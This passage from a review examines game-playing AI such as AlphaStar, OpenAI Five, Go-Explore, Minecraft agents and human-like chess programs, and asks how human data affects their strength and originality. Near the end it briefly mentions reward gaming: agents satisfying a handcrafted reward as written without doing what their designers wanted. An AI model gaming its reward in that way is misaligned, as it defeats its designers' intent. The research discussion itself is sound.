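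TStarBot1 also ran into the kind of obstacle that Vinyals and colleagues describe. It came to rely on the zergling rush, an early attack with cheap units, and rarely produced the advanced units that take many steps to unlock. Sun and colleagues attribute this to weak exploration and a lack of varied opponents. TStarBot1 won 2 and lost 9 informal games against middling to fairly good human players, from the Platinum and Diamond leagues. It lost consistently once a player noticed the rush.

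### How strong and how human AlphaStar became

DeepMind entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online server. After imitation alone, its average rating was 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked players. It was above 99.5 per cent after 27 days of league training and above 99.8 per cent after 44 days. Its final ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg.

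This is extremely good play, but not superhuman. By the same method, Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project. Because the matches were anonymous, opponents also could not study AlphaStar and prepare for it. An earlier version had beaten TLO and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. But that version had looser limits on its speed and could see more of the map at once, and TLO was not playing his usual race.

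AlphaStar is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a program far beyond the players it first imitated. Unlike the AlphaGo programs, though, it did not show that a program that starts from human games can surpass the best human players.

There is some evidence that starting from human data left a lasting bias. AlphaStar could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can, and could aim some actions more precisely. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior". If they are right, human data kept the agent away from options that no human had. This suited DeepMind because it made the matches fairer. The evidence is an impression of AlphaStar's play, supported by a statement from TLO, and DeepMind reports no test of whether an agent without the prior would have used the abilities.

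Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, disputes how humanlike AlphaStar's control was. Liu studied 90 of its replays and found that many of its decisions relied on precision that people can't match, such as picking out injured workers from an overlapping crowd during a fight. In its Protoss games, it also made 58 per cent more effective actions per minute than its opponents, excluding camera movements. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an agent can imitate the kinds of actions people take but carry them out faster and more accurately.

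In another ablation, doubling the limit on AlphaStar's action rate lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have focused more on refining small-scale fighting than on learning diverse strategies. As in the aircraft problem, an easy improvement may have drawn training away from a harder but more valuable one.

### Did human data make its strategies dull?

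Professionals who advised DeepMind found AlphaStar's play original. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said its strategies and style were "entirely its own", which he credited to the league training, and he wondered how much of the game professionals had explored.

Liu came to nearly the opposite view, arguing that the rewards for following human plans and the KL penalty both discourage new tactics. In 93.3 per cent of its Zerg games, AlphaStar followed the same plan of building a second base and then attacking with units called ravagers. It also lost to a slight variation on the cannon rush, a well-known trick in which a player secretly builds defensive towers near the opponent's base. Liu proposes that future programs drop such uses of human data one by one until none is left.

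The complaint about repetition seems fair, but human data probably didn't cause it. The imitation policy varied its play from game to game, so the narrowing must have happened during reinforcement learning. Liu gives the same explanation, suggesting that league training produces a single best response to the other agents. The two methods Liu criticises also raised AlphaStar's rating in the ablation, although it measured strength, not originality.

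One of Liu's examples even suggests that AlphaStar had too little human knowledge. For minutes, its army kept attacking lurkers, which are invisible unless the opponent has a unit that can detect them. AlphaStar could have built a detector but never did. Building one is such a standard response that a team at Tencent wrote it into their program by hand.

### Replications with less computing power

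That team's successor to TStarBot1 was TStarBot-X (Han, Xiong and colleagues, *TStarBot-X*, 2020). The team first tried to follow AlphaStar's method, starting from a policy that imitated 309,571 human games between Zerg players. They could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and process them at 1/30 of its rate. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. One was the zergling rush, which had also trapped TStarBot1 when it started from random weights. At this smaller scale, a human start, a KL penalty and human plans were therefore not enough to keep the agent from settling on an early attack.

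Han and colleagues succeeded after adding more human knowledge. They fine-tuned six more imitation policies, each on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for exploiters. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as producing a detector after seeing lurkers. After 57 days of training on 144 graphics processors, the program won 35 of 36 games against players ranked Master or Grandmaster, the top two leagues. Like TStarBot1, it played only Zerg against Zerg on one map, and it had no camera restriction.

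Han and colleagues' imitation policy was weaker than AlphaStar's, and they concluded that the KL penalty keeping the main agent close to it prevented efficient improvement. On day 42 they added a second penalty, which used the moving reference policy described in the previous section. During the first four minutes of each game, it kept the agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier. The agent's strength then rose markedly, which fits the idea that a penalty towards human play helps most when the human policy is good. But their published training objective still includes the original penalty, so the improvement does not show what would have happened without it.

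Smaller projects had mixed results. In *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) shrank AlphaStar to run on an ordinary commercial machine and described its final performance as not ideal. They also argued that heavy use of human data favours imitation over new strategies, but reported no experiment on this. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) trained a program for about ten days on a PC with one graphics card. The program first imitated about 18,000 human games, then improved significantly through reinforcement learning. A good or bad result at this scale is weak evidence of how human data affects a full-sized run.

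The most successful replication, described in *SCC* (2020), also learned by imitating people before moving to reinforcement learning, and it used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power. It beat top professionals at a live event, and *SCC* reports that it discovered strategies "unseen from human plays". If so, starting from human data did not prevent new strategies in StarCraft, just as it did not prevent move 37 in Go. Liu points out that the program seems to have played without a camera restriction and acted faster than AlphaStar, which makes its wins weaker evidence of strategic skill.

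### Using human data differently

Later work has also changed what programs take from human games. AlphaStar learned a complete policy by imitating human replays. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues instead extracted macro-actions from recordings of expert play, which reduced the number of available actions by an order of magnitude.

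*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), by contrast, used only human games. Its agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses the rewards in recorded games without playing new ones during training. They won 90 per cent of games against AlphaStar's published imitation agent. Plain imitation had therefore left a good deal of useful information in the replays unused, and some of the improvement over an imitation policy needs no new exploration.

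Neither approach replaces the missing experiment, a full-length AlphaStar run from random weights. Cost may be one reason it is missing. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating the training of all 12 agents in AlphaStar's league would cost an independent researcher about $3.2 million, not counting tuning and evaluation. By the same calculation, training a single agent from scratch for the full 44 days would cost about $270,000. That run would at least show whether the agent could improve past the rating of 149 with more training.

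## Hard exploration without human demonstrations

TStarBot1 learned StarCraft II with hand-written macro-actions in place of human replays. Random play almost never earns a reward in Dota 2, Montezuma's Revenge or Minecraft, but programs have done well in all three without demonstrations, using other substitutes that their designers supplied.

### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. OpenAI trained its program, OpenAI Five, by self-play from June 2018 to April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game takes about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go, and that each step offers 8,000 to 80,000 actions on average, depending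 on the hero. OpenAI Five did not use tree search to improve its choices.

Its main substitute for demonstrations was a detailed reward. The program received 5 for a win, 0.006 for each unit of gold, and additional reward for damaging enemy buildings, and it lost 1 when its hero died. OpenAI's team chose these amounts at the start of the project, using their own familiarity with the game to reward what players generally agree is good.

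Hand-written scripts made some decisions, including which items to buy, which abilities to upgrade, and how to use the courier that delivers items. Berner and colleagues point out that AlphaStar handled similar decisions, such as its build order, with statistics from human replays. OpenAI also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed items that let a player control several units at once.

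OpenAI also gave the program some help with exploration during training. A powerful creature called Roshan kills weak heroes, so a program could learn to avoid it long before it is strong enough to win. OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that it was sometimes easy to kill. OpenAI used human game data only to vary the scripted purchases during training, drawing the extra items from those that people usually buy.

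All this still required enormous computing power, about 770 petaflop/s-days in total. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day. At its peak, training used 1,536 graphics processors to update the network and 172,800 ordinary processors to run games.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and then both of its games at The International, Dota 2's main tournament. From that October onwards, it won all 12 of its major matches against professional teams, including a 2–0 victory over the world champions, OG, in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, or about 99 per cent excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned. So a program trained without human demonstrations reached superhuman strength in a restricted version of Dota 2.

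The game and the network kept changing while OpenAI was developing OpenAI Five, and it carried the learned weights through more than twenty changes instead of starting again. It later trained a new network from scratch in the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computing power. The new network won over 98 per cent of games against the original. The inherited weights may have held the original back, but the new run also benefited from settings that OpenAI had worked out along the way. The inherited weights came from the program's own play, so any harm they did was not caused by human habits.

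### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and collects keys. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that hundreds of precise actions can separate one reward from the next. Ordinary tree search scores nothing because there are too many situations to explore. AlphaGo Zero's search, by contrast, had a learned network to guide it and a result at the end of every game.

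One early approach to hard exploration was to learn from demonstrations. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes a method by Hester and colleagues that combined imitation with reinforcement learning and achieved good results on Atari games from a few minutes of recorded play. Salimans and Chen used a single demonstration. Their "backward algorithm" starts the program near the end of the recorded game and moves the starting point earlier as the program improves, so the program never has to find the whole route by chance.

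Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, kept a modified version of the backward algorithm but took the person out. Their method, Go-Explore, produces its own demonstrations. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together by shrinking each image to a coarse grey version. It then repeats a simple cycle:

1. Pick a situation from the archive, favouring promising ones.
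2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Take 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led there.

Saved states reduce the number of tries that random exploration needs, much as intermediate rewards do. Because Go-Explore can save its progress after each difficult stage, the expected numbers of tries for each stage roughly add up instead of multiplying, even if most stages earn no reward.

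The recorded actions would fail if the game varied even slightly, so a second phase trains a network to succeed despite random disturbances. This phase uses the backward algorithm, with Go-Explore's best routes in place of the human demonstration that Salimans and Chen used. Machine-made demonstrations therefore replaced human ones almost directly, and the results were very good.

| Agent | Restores saved states | Given domain knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
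|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm in the comparison | – | – | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, returning by its own play | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The scores are averages. Pitfall is another Atari game with very rare rewards. The average human is not an expert. Only the version with both saved states and domain knowledge exceeded the human record for Montezuma's Revenge, which was 1.2 million.

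Ecoffet and colleagues supplied modest domain knowledge through small programs that read the character's room and position from the screen, and in Montezuma's Revenge also the level and the keys held. Go-Explore used these facts instead of the shrunken image to distinguish situations, which raised its score in Montezuma's Revenge about 40-fold. The researchers didn't specify where to go, but they did decide that rooms and keys mattered and that the flicker of a torch did not.

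Saved states also helped, although the table doesn't isolate their effect, because the version without them was trained differently. It learned to return to earlier situations by playing, and its scores were still rising when training ended. It also had the domain knowledge, so these results don't show how Go-Explore would do without both saved states and domain knowledge.

A robot experiment separates the effect of domain knowledge from that of returning to saved states a little better. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only if it succeeded. A comparison program had the same domain knowledge as Go-Explore and earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but it did not return to saved states. It never found the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its exploration phase. After its second phase, Go-Explore succeeded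 in 99 per cent of trials. Domain knowledge was therefore not enough without a reliable way of returning to earlier progress. Restoring a saved state is easy in a simulator but impossible with a physical robot.

### Minecraft

Two teams tried reinforcement learning from scratch on very different tasks in Minecraft, so their results are less contradictory than they seem. One team found that it hardly worked, and the other used it to find diamonds.

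To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player must collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, use that to mine iron, and make an iron pickaxe. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted a program to make a diamond pickaxe using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person. Experienced players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make one.

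Online videos show many people playing Minecraft, but not which keys they press. OpenAI therefore recorded about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors and trained a network to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a policy then learned to imitate the labelled play. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to improve a smaller version of the policy over about 1.3 million ten-minute games, rewarding it for each item on the way to the diamond pickaxe.

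The same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward when it started from random weights. The program never learned to collect logs reliably, which is usually the first step. Breaking a log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing the tree. If a random policy attacks half the time, it succeeds about once in 10^18 tries. Rewarding each item did not help, because the program rarely obtained even the first one.

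The policy trained on general video learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt the ore. Baker and colleagues suggest that it was initially too unlikely to smelt, even when it had the materials. The policy got much further when they first gave it extra imitation training on videos of the early game. After reinforcement learning, this version made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 per cent of games, collected diamonds in almost 20 per cent, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal did so in 57, 15 and 12 per cent of games, respectively.

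The extra training had only refined skills the policy already had, yet it led to success at much later stages of the game, probably because better early play brought the policy to those stages often enough for reinforcement learning to improve its weak skills there. If so, starting from human data can help reinforcement learning find a strategy even when the initial policy doesn't contain a good version of the whole strategy. The program also needed a KL penalty towards the imitation policy. Without one, it stalled after about 100,000 games, having learned to make only the simplest wooden items.

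*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) then reported that the program DreamerV3 had collected diamonds from scratch. DreamerV3 uses its own experience to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It trains its policy largely on short imagined sequences from this model, so it can learn a lot from each minute of actual play. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, each using one graphics processor for about nine days.

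But DreamerV3 did not face the log problem that had stopped OpenAI's program. Its version of the game made blocks easier to break, because a policy that chooses actions partly at random can't easily hold a key down for long. It could also craft an item with a single command instead of dragging ingredients around a menu, and it received a list of what it was carrying. Like OpenAI's program, it earned rewards for items along the way.

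These changes seem to account for much of the difference. Hafner and colleagues also ran several standard reinforcement learning algorithms in the simplified game. None found a diamond, but some learned to make an iron pickaxe without human data or a world model. In OpenAI's version, reinforcement learning from scratch had not learned to collect logs reliably. Simpler controls therefore let standard algorithms learn most of the steps towards a diamond, and the world model made the last step possible.

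Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) returned to human data and to mouse and keyboard controls in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings, imitated the relevant parts, and then practised by reinforcement learning entirely inside the model. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of hour-long tests and obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent.

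| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play used | About 70,000 hours of video and 2,000 hours of recordings | None | 2,541 hours of recordings |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Practice in the game | 14 billion frames | 100 million steps | None |
| Hardware | 720 graphics processors for 9 days, for the larger imitation policy alone | 1 graphics processor for 9 days | 256 to 1,024 TPUs |
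| Maximum game length | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% of games | Found in all 10 training runs | 0.7% of games |

The last row can't be used to rank the programs. Every DreamerV3 run found a diamond at some point in training, but not necessarily in every game. Dreamer 4 was meant to learn without any practice in the real environment, because practising with a half-trained robot can be dangerous. That ruled out exploration from scratch, so its use of human data does not show that a program free to practise would need such data.

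Dreamer 4 also used much of its human data to learn how the game works rather than what people prefer to do. When only 100 hours of the recordings kept their action labels, the world model still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well, by Hafner and colleagues' measures. A policy trained in a world model learned from human recordings need not pick up human habits, but Dreamer 4's policy also imitated human play and was penalized during training for moving away from it.

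### What the substitutes cost

Most of these projects still used human knowledge, in the form of rewards, easier training situations, descriptions of what matters on the screen, or simpler controls. Researchers sometimes say explicitly that such help can take the place of demonstrations. In *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) trained programs to gather coins in a virtual field. Programs that first imitated a person and then used reinforcement learning beat the human average in 78 per cent of cases, while reinforcement learning alone did much worse within the same limit of 10 million steps. The researchers accept that reinforcement learning alone could have caught up with many more steps. More frequent rewards would probably have helped too, but the researchers avoided them because they would have given the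 program prior knowledge that the human players lacked.

A handcrafted reward can mislead a program just as a human habit can. OpenAI's heroes tended to move as a group of five along one path, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources elsewhere. OpenAI added a penalty for leaving assigned areas, although a later test found that this made little difference. A team member also discovered that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because the change hardly affected the handcrafted reward. Dharna and colleagues collect cases from many fields in which programs satisfy a reward as written without doing what its designers wanted.

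Scripts and simplified controls can restrict a program more than starting from human data does. If a script decides what OpenAI Five buys, the program cannot learn a better order of purchases, whereas a program that learned its purchases from people could still change them. Berner and colleagues believed that OpenAI Five could eventually have played better with fewer scripts, but they had little reason to remove them once it was beating the best players. They also found that giving the program control of a new action was risky, because it might quickly learn never to use that action, as with aircraft in StarCraft.

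In a small experiment, OpenAI removed all the intermediate rewards from Dota 2 and rewarded only the final result, but kept the scripts and the restricted choice of heroes. Training became much slower, but the program still learned to beat a hand-coded bot consistently. It reached 155 on OpenAI's rating scale, where random play scores 0, the bot about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. The program therefore didn't need handcrafted rewards to learn to play reasonably well, though it is unclear whether a program could have become superhuman without them at an affordable cost.

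The Generals.io program fits the pattern even less well, since it beat the best human players with no human data and a reward only for winning or losing. Self-play may explain both cases. When two beginners play each other, one can still win, so the program gets some information from its first games. In Montezuma's Revenge or Minecraft, a beginner has no equally weak opponent and may never see a reward. Dota 2 also has computer-controlled units that constantly attack both bases, which should help end even a badly played game. In StarCraft II, by contrast, two beginners may never destroy all of each other's buildings.

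However, rewarding the winner does not always lead to useful learning. In Pommerman, a game where players try to blow each other up, a player exploring at random often dies from its own bomb. Its opponent is then rewarded for winning without having done anything useful. Programs commonly learn never to place bombs, which keeps them alive but leaves them no way to attack. Kartal and colleagues solved part of this problem without human demonstrations or extra rewards. They let a tree search play some of the training games, with only about 100 simulations per move, and trained a network to imitate its choices while also learning from the results. On a small two-player version of the game, the network learned faster and played better in the end than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. The search played well below expert level, but it looked far enough ahead to avoid many of the deaths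 that had made exploration unproductive.

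## Predicting human moves versus playing strong moves

Imitation learning trains a program to predict what a person would do, but the aim of a game is to win. DeepMind's two main Go papers seem to give conflicting evidence about how much predicting human moves helps a program win. In the 2016 paper, networks that predicted human moves slightly better were much stronger players. In the 2017 paper, AlphaGo Zero's network predicted professionals' moves less well than a network trained on human games, but it was part of a far stronger player.

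### Prediction and strength in Go

For the first AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues trained imitation networks of several sizes and played each against the match version's policy network. The table shows five of the imitation networks. The number of filters is the number of patterns each layer can detect. Some networks averaged their predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board.

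| Network | Human moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo's search | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 filters (match version) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 filters, eight views | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |
| 192 filters, eight views, fewer inputs | 55.8% | 42% | 3% | 36.8 ms |

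Going from 128 to 256 filters improved prediction accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, but it raised the win rate without search from 36 to 67 per cent, a gain of about 220 Elo. Each player makes about 75 moves in a typical game of Go, so 1.3 points is roughly one more correct prediction per game. This small difference probably matters so much because a single move can decide a game.

Prediction accuracy also counts every move equally, though some moves affect the result of a game more than others. Averaging over eight views added another 1.1 points of accuracy, but wins without search rose only from 67 to 69 per cent. The network in the last row had no inputs about ladders or the number of stones a move would capture. It predicted human moves slightly better than the match network but won only 42 per cent of games against it, presumably because it missed moves that decide fights.

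Speed also mattered in the search. The most accurate network took more than ten times as long per position as the match network, so with it the search could examine far fewer positions and won only 5 per cent of games.

For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues tested how well networks predicted moves in professional games. The imitation network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0 per cent after the three-day run and 51.3 per cent after the 40-day run, which used a larger network. The stronger of the two self-taught networks was the better predictor, but both were less accurate than the imitation network. In the same paper, merging the policy and value networks made the program stronger but slightly reduced its accuracy on professional moves.

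### When the two goals part

A simple model accounts for both results. Suppose every position has one best move, and people find it half the time. A program that always plays the best move then predicts people correctly half the time. A weak program usually does worse because it misses good moves that people find. Making it stronger therefore also makes it a better predictor. But to predict more than half of people's moves, a program has to predict some of their mistakes, and it will make those mistakes itself if it plays the moves it predicts.

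The 2016 networks still had many good human moves to learn. Without search, AlphaGo's imitation network had a rating of 1,517, while the program Crazy Stone, ranked 6 dan on the KGS server, had a rating of 1,929. Every player in the network's training data was ranked 6 dan or higher. The network was therefore weaker than the players it imitated, and predicting their moves better mostly meant playing better. AlphaGo Zero had much less to gain from copying the human moves it did not already choose.

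Positions often have several good moves, so AlphaGo Zero's lower accuracy at predicting professionals' moves doesn't mean that it found a better move each time it disagreed with them. AlphaZero's separate training runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez that were about equally good. Arbitrary preferences like these lower prediction accuracy without affecting strength, so we can't use the accuracy gap to estimate how many superhuman strategies AlphaGo Zero had found.

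### Maia and other human-like chess programs

Chess provides a more detailed test, because the website Lichess publishes games by players of every level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used these games to compare Stockfish with two kinds of neural-network program. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero. Maia has a network like AlphaZero's but learns only to predict human moves and uses no search. The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1,100 to 1,900. Their tests left out moves made with under 30 seconds left and most memorised opening moves.

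| Program | Player rating it predicted best | Accuracy at that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 1,900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 1,900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version listed | 1,100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version listed | 1,900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1,200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1,700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1,900 | 52.9% |

Websites often weaken Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it searches, which makes it easier to beat but doesn't make it play like a weak human. At almost every rating, the versions that searched deepest predicted people's moves best, even though they played far better than those people. The depth-15 version was also about five percentage points more accurate at predicting players rated 1,900 than players rated 1,100. That fits the simple model, since better players choose the engine's move more often.

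Leela trained through self-play, without any human games. As it became stronger, its best accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 26 to 46 per cent. But the lowest accuracy of any Maia version, within the range of ratings that Maia trained on, was also about 46 per cent. Maia was more accurate on nearly all kinds of human move, including serious mistakes, which a strong engine is designed to avoid.

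Later programs predict human moves even better. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which processes the whole sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared the programs on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes.

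| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Some of this progress comes from information that is of little use for finding good moves. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) presents a small network that also takes the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock as input. Adding the earlier moves raised its accuracy by 5.2 points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.4. Neither affects which move is objectively best, except through a few rules such as the one on repeated positions. They help predict human moves because people follow plans and play differently when short of time. Otter reached 55.2 per cent overall, but on slower games than those in Maia-3's test set, so the two figures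 aren't comparable.

Monroe and colleagues argue that human compatibility and performance need not conflict, because their network design improved both. A network with this design, trained on Leela's self-play games, added over 100 Elo to the Leela engine, which later beat Stockfish in several tournaments. But they trained separate networks on different data for the two purposes, so a design can be good at learning either human moves or strong moves without one policy being best at both.

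### Search that stays close to human play

A single policy can sometimes improve at both predicting human moves and playing strong ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that adding a small tree search to Maia reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 points. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* found that this effect depends on how closely the search follows the human prior. The experiments used 50 simulations per move, with networks trained on human games to propose moves and evaluate positions, and varied c, the exploration constant in the selection rule. A high c acts like a strong KL penalty for departing from human play, while a low c makes the search rely more on its position evaluations.

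| Network and players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, chess players rated 1,100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500, chess players rated 1,500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900, chess players rated 1,900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a suitable c, search made every network better at predicting human moves and also much stronger. In some settings, the network with search won more than 90 per cent of games against the same network without it, while still predicting human moves better. Both sides picked moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, so search may have won partly by avoiding occasional blunders that the network alone would have played.

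Search can help a network predict human moves because people also look ahead. The gain was 0.2 points for players rated 1,100 and 1.1 points for those rated 1,900, and the best value of c was lower for the stronger players. Each Maia network gained even more from search when predicting players rated above those it had trained on. So careful search adds something to a network similar to what people add to their play as they improve. But with c at 0.5, every network predicted human moves less well than without search.

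The same pattern appears among elite players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Maia-3 propose 16 moves, scored them with Stockfish, and trained a small network on human games to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the scores. For blitz players rated above 3,000, prediction accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The benefit was clearest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it, which suggests that the players were calculating. Carlson first removed accounts run by engines or flagged for breaking the site's rules, which had supplied at least three quarters of the raw data at this level, leaving only 105 verified human players. Otherwise, the Stockfish scores would partly have been used to predict other engines' moves.

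Carlson found almost no gain for players rated 2,500 to 2,800, but this doesn't mean they calculate less. In that range, the data included Stockfish's scores only for rapid games, about 6 per cent of the positions, so the network usually had no search results to learn from.

In 99.7 per cent of decisions by players rated above 3,000, the move played was among the 16 that Maia-3 proposed. So even the best human players seem to gain most of their advantage by choosing well among moves that a human prior already suggests. A method that scores only these 16 moves can predict human moves very well, but it would probably exclude a move as unusual as AlphaGo's move 37.

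Human-like play can also help a program win when other players' behaviour matters. In Diplomacy, seven players move at the same time and need one another's cooperation. The KL-regularized search paper found that a search with a light penalty for departing from human play scored about 5 per cent better than one without. The opponents were policies trained to imitate people, so knowing human habits was directly useful. The penalised search also predicted human moves better than the search without the penalty, though never clearly better than imitation alone.

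The paper also tested two earlier Diplomacy programs that had trained by self-play. The one that started from scratch predicted 29.1 per cent of human choices, while the one that started from a human policy predicted 37.8 per cent. This suggests that a human start can still affect how a program plays after self-play, although the two training methods may have differed in other ways.

### How far imitation alone can go

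A network trained to imitate human players can outplay them, as Zhang and colleagues found when they trained networks on weak players' chess games. They also showed that a network that copies the players' move frequencies exactly earns only the average of their scores. To beat the best player, it has to favour its most probable moves, and those moves must be better on average than that player's. This can happen even when the network learns from a single player, if that player's mistakes are random.

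A setting called temperature controls how strongly a network favours its most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, it samples moves at their original probabilities, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues' networks played better than the people they learned from only at low temperatures. For the network trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, averaged over the positions in 100 games. Most of the gain came from large improvements in relatively few positions, much as getting a few important moves right made a large difference in AlphaGo's 2016 data.

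Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of variety for the failure of the network trained on players rated up to 1,500, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data from stronger players. But perhaps none of their three networks could play much above 1,500, whatever the data. This simpler explanation also fits the ratings, since the two networks trained on weaker players stopped at about 1,500 as well. All three had the same modest size and were given only the text of the moves, not the board.

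Maia, a different kind of network that takes the board position as input, shows a similar pattern. According to the KL-regularized search paper, the weakest versions seem to outplay the people they imitate, while Maia 1900 is hundreds of Elo weaker than its human counterparts. The exception is bullet chess, where players have about a minute for the whole game and must rely on intuition. This suggests another problem besides lack of variety. Stronger players calculate when they have time, and a network that chooses moves without search may fail to reproduce the results of that calculation.

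The quality of the teacher also matters. Monroe and colleagues trained a large network to imitate the moves chosen by Leela's search. Without searching, it played at 2,374 on their rating scale, ahead of an earlier network of the same general kind that had reached grandmaster strength. A network can therefore learn a good deal of calculation through imitation alone, at least if it is large enough and its teacher calculates well. Human games provide weaker examples and record only one chosen move per position, whereas Leela's records include how much its search explored each alternative.

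### Individual and shared mistakes

Suppose players choose the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time and each of six worse moves 10 per cent of the time. A network that has learned to predict their moves, and always plays the most probable one, will play the best move every time. If the players still chose the best move 40 per cent of the time but made one particular mistake 55 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, the network would always play the more common mistake.

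Temperature changes the result gradually. In its usual form, a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| | Scattered mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Network plays the best move at temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| At temperature 0.5 | 73% | 34% |
| At temperature 0.25 | 98% | 22% |
| Always playing the most probable move | 100% | 0% |
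| Human moves that this most probable move predicts | 40% | 55% |

Averaging removes individual mistakes but strengthens shared ones, and we can't tell which is happening from prediction accuracy. As the last row shows, the network predicts human moves better in the position where it always plays the wrong move. A perfect player would predict only 40 per cent of human moves in either position.

In a hypothetical game, players tend to make the same mistake in a fifth of positions and a variety of mistakes in the rest. A network trained on their games that always plays its most probable move finds the best move 80 per cent of the time, twice as often as the players do. It also predicts 43 per cent of their moves, while a perfect player's choices would match 40 per cent. The network would look very successful on both measures, yet it would repeat the shared mistake every time. A three-point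 difference in prediction accuracy can therefore mean that the network and a perfect player choose different moves in one position out of five.

Search can correct a shared mistake like this one. The best move still has a prior of 0.4, so the search will try it almost at once and can switch to it if the evaluation is good. Correcting the mistake requires information about which moves lead to wins, which a move's popularity doesn't provide.

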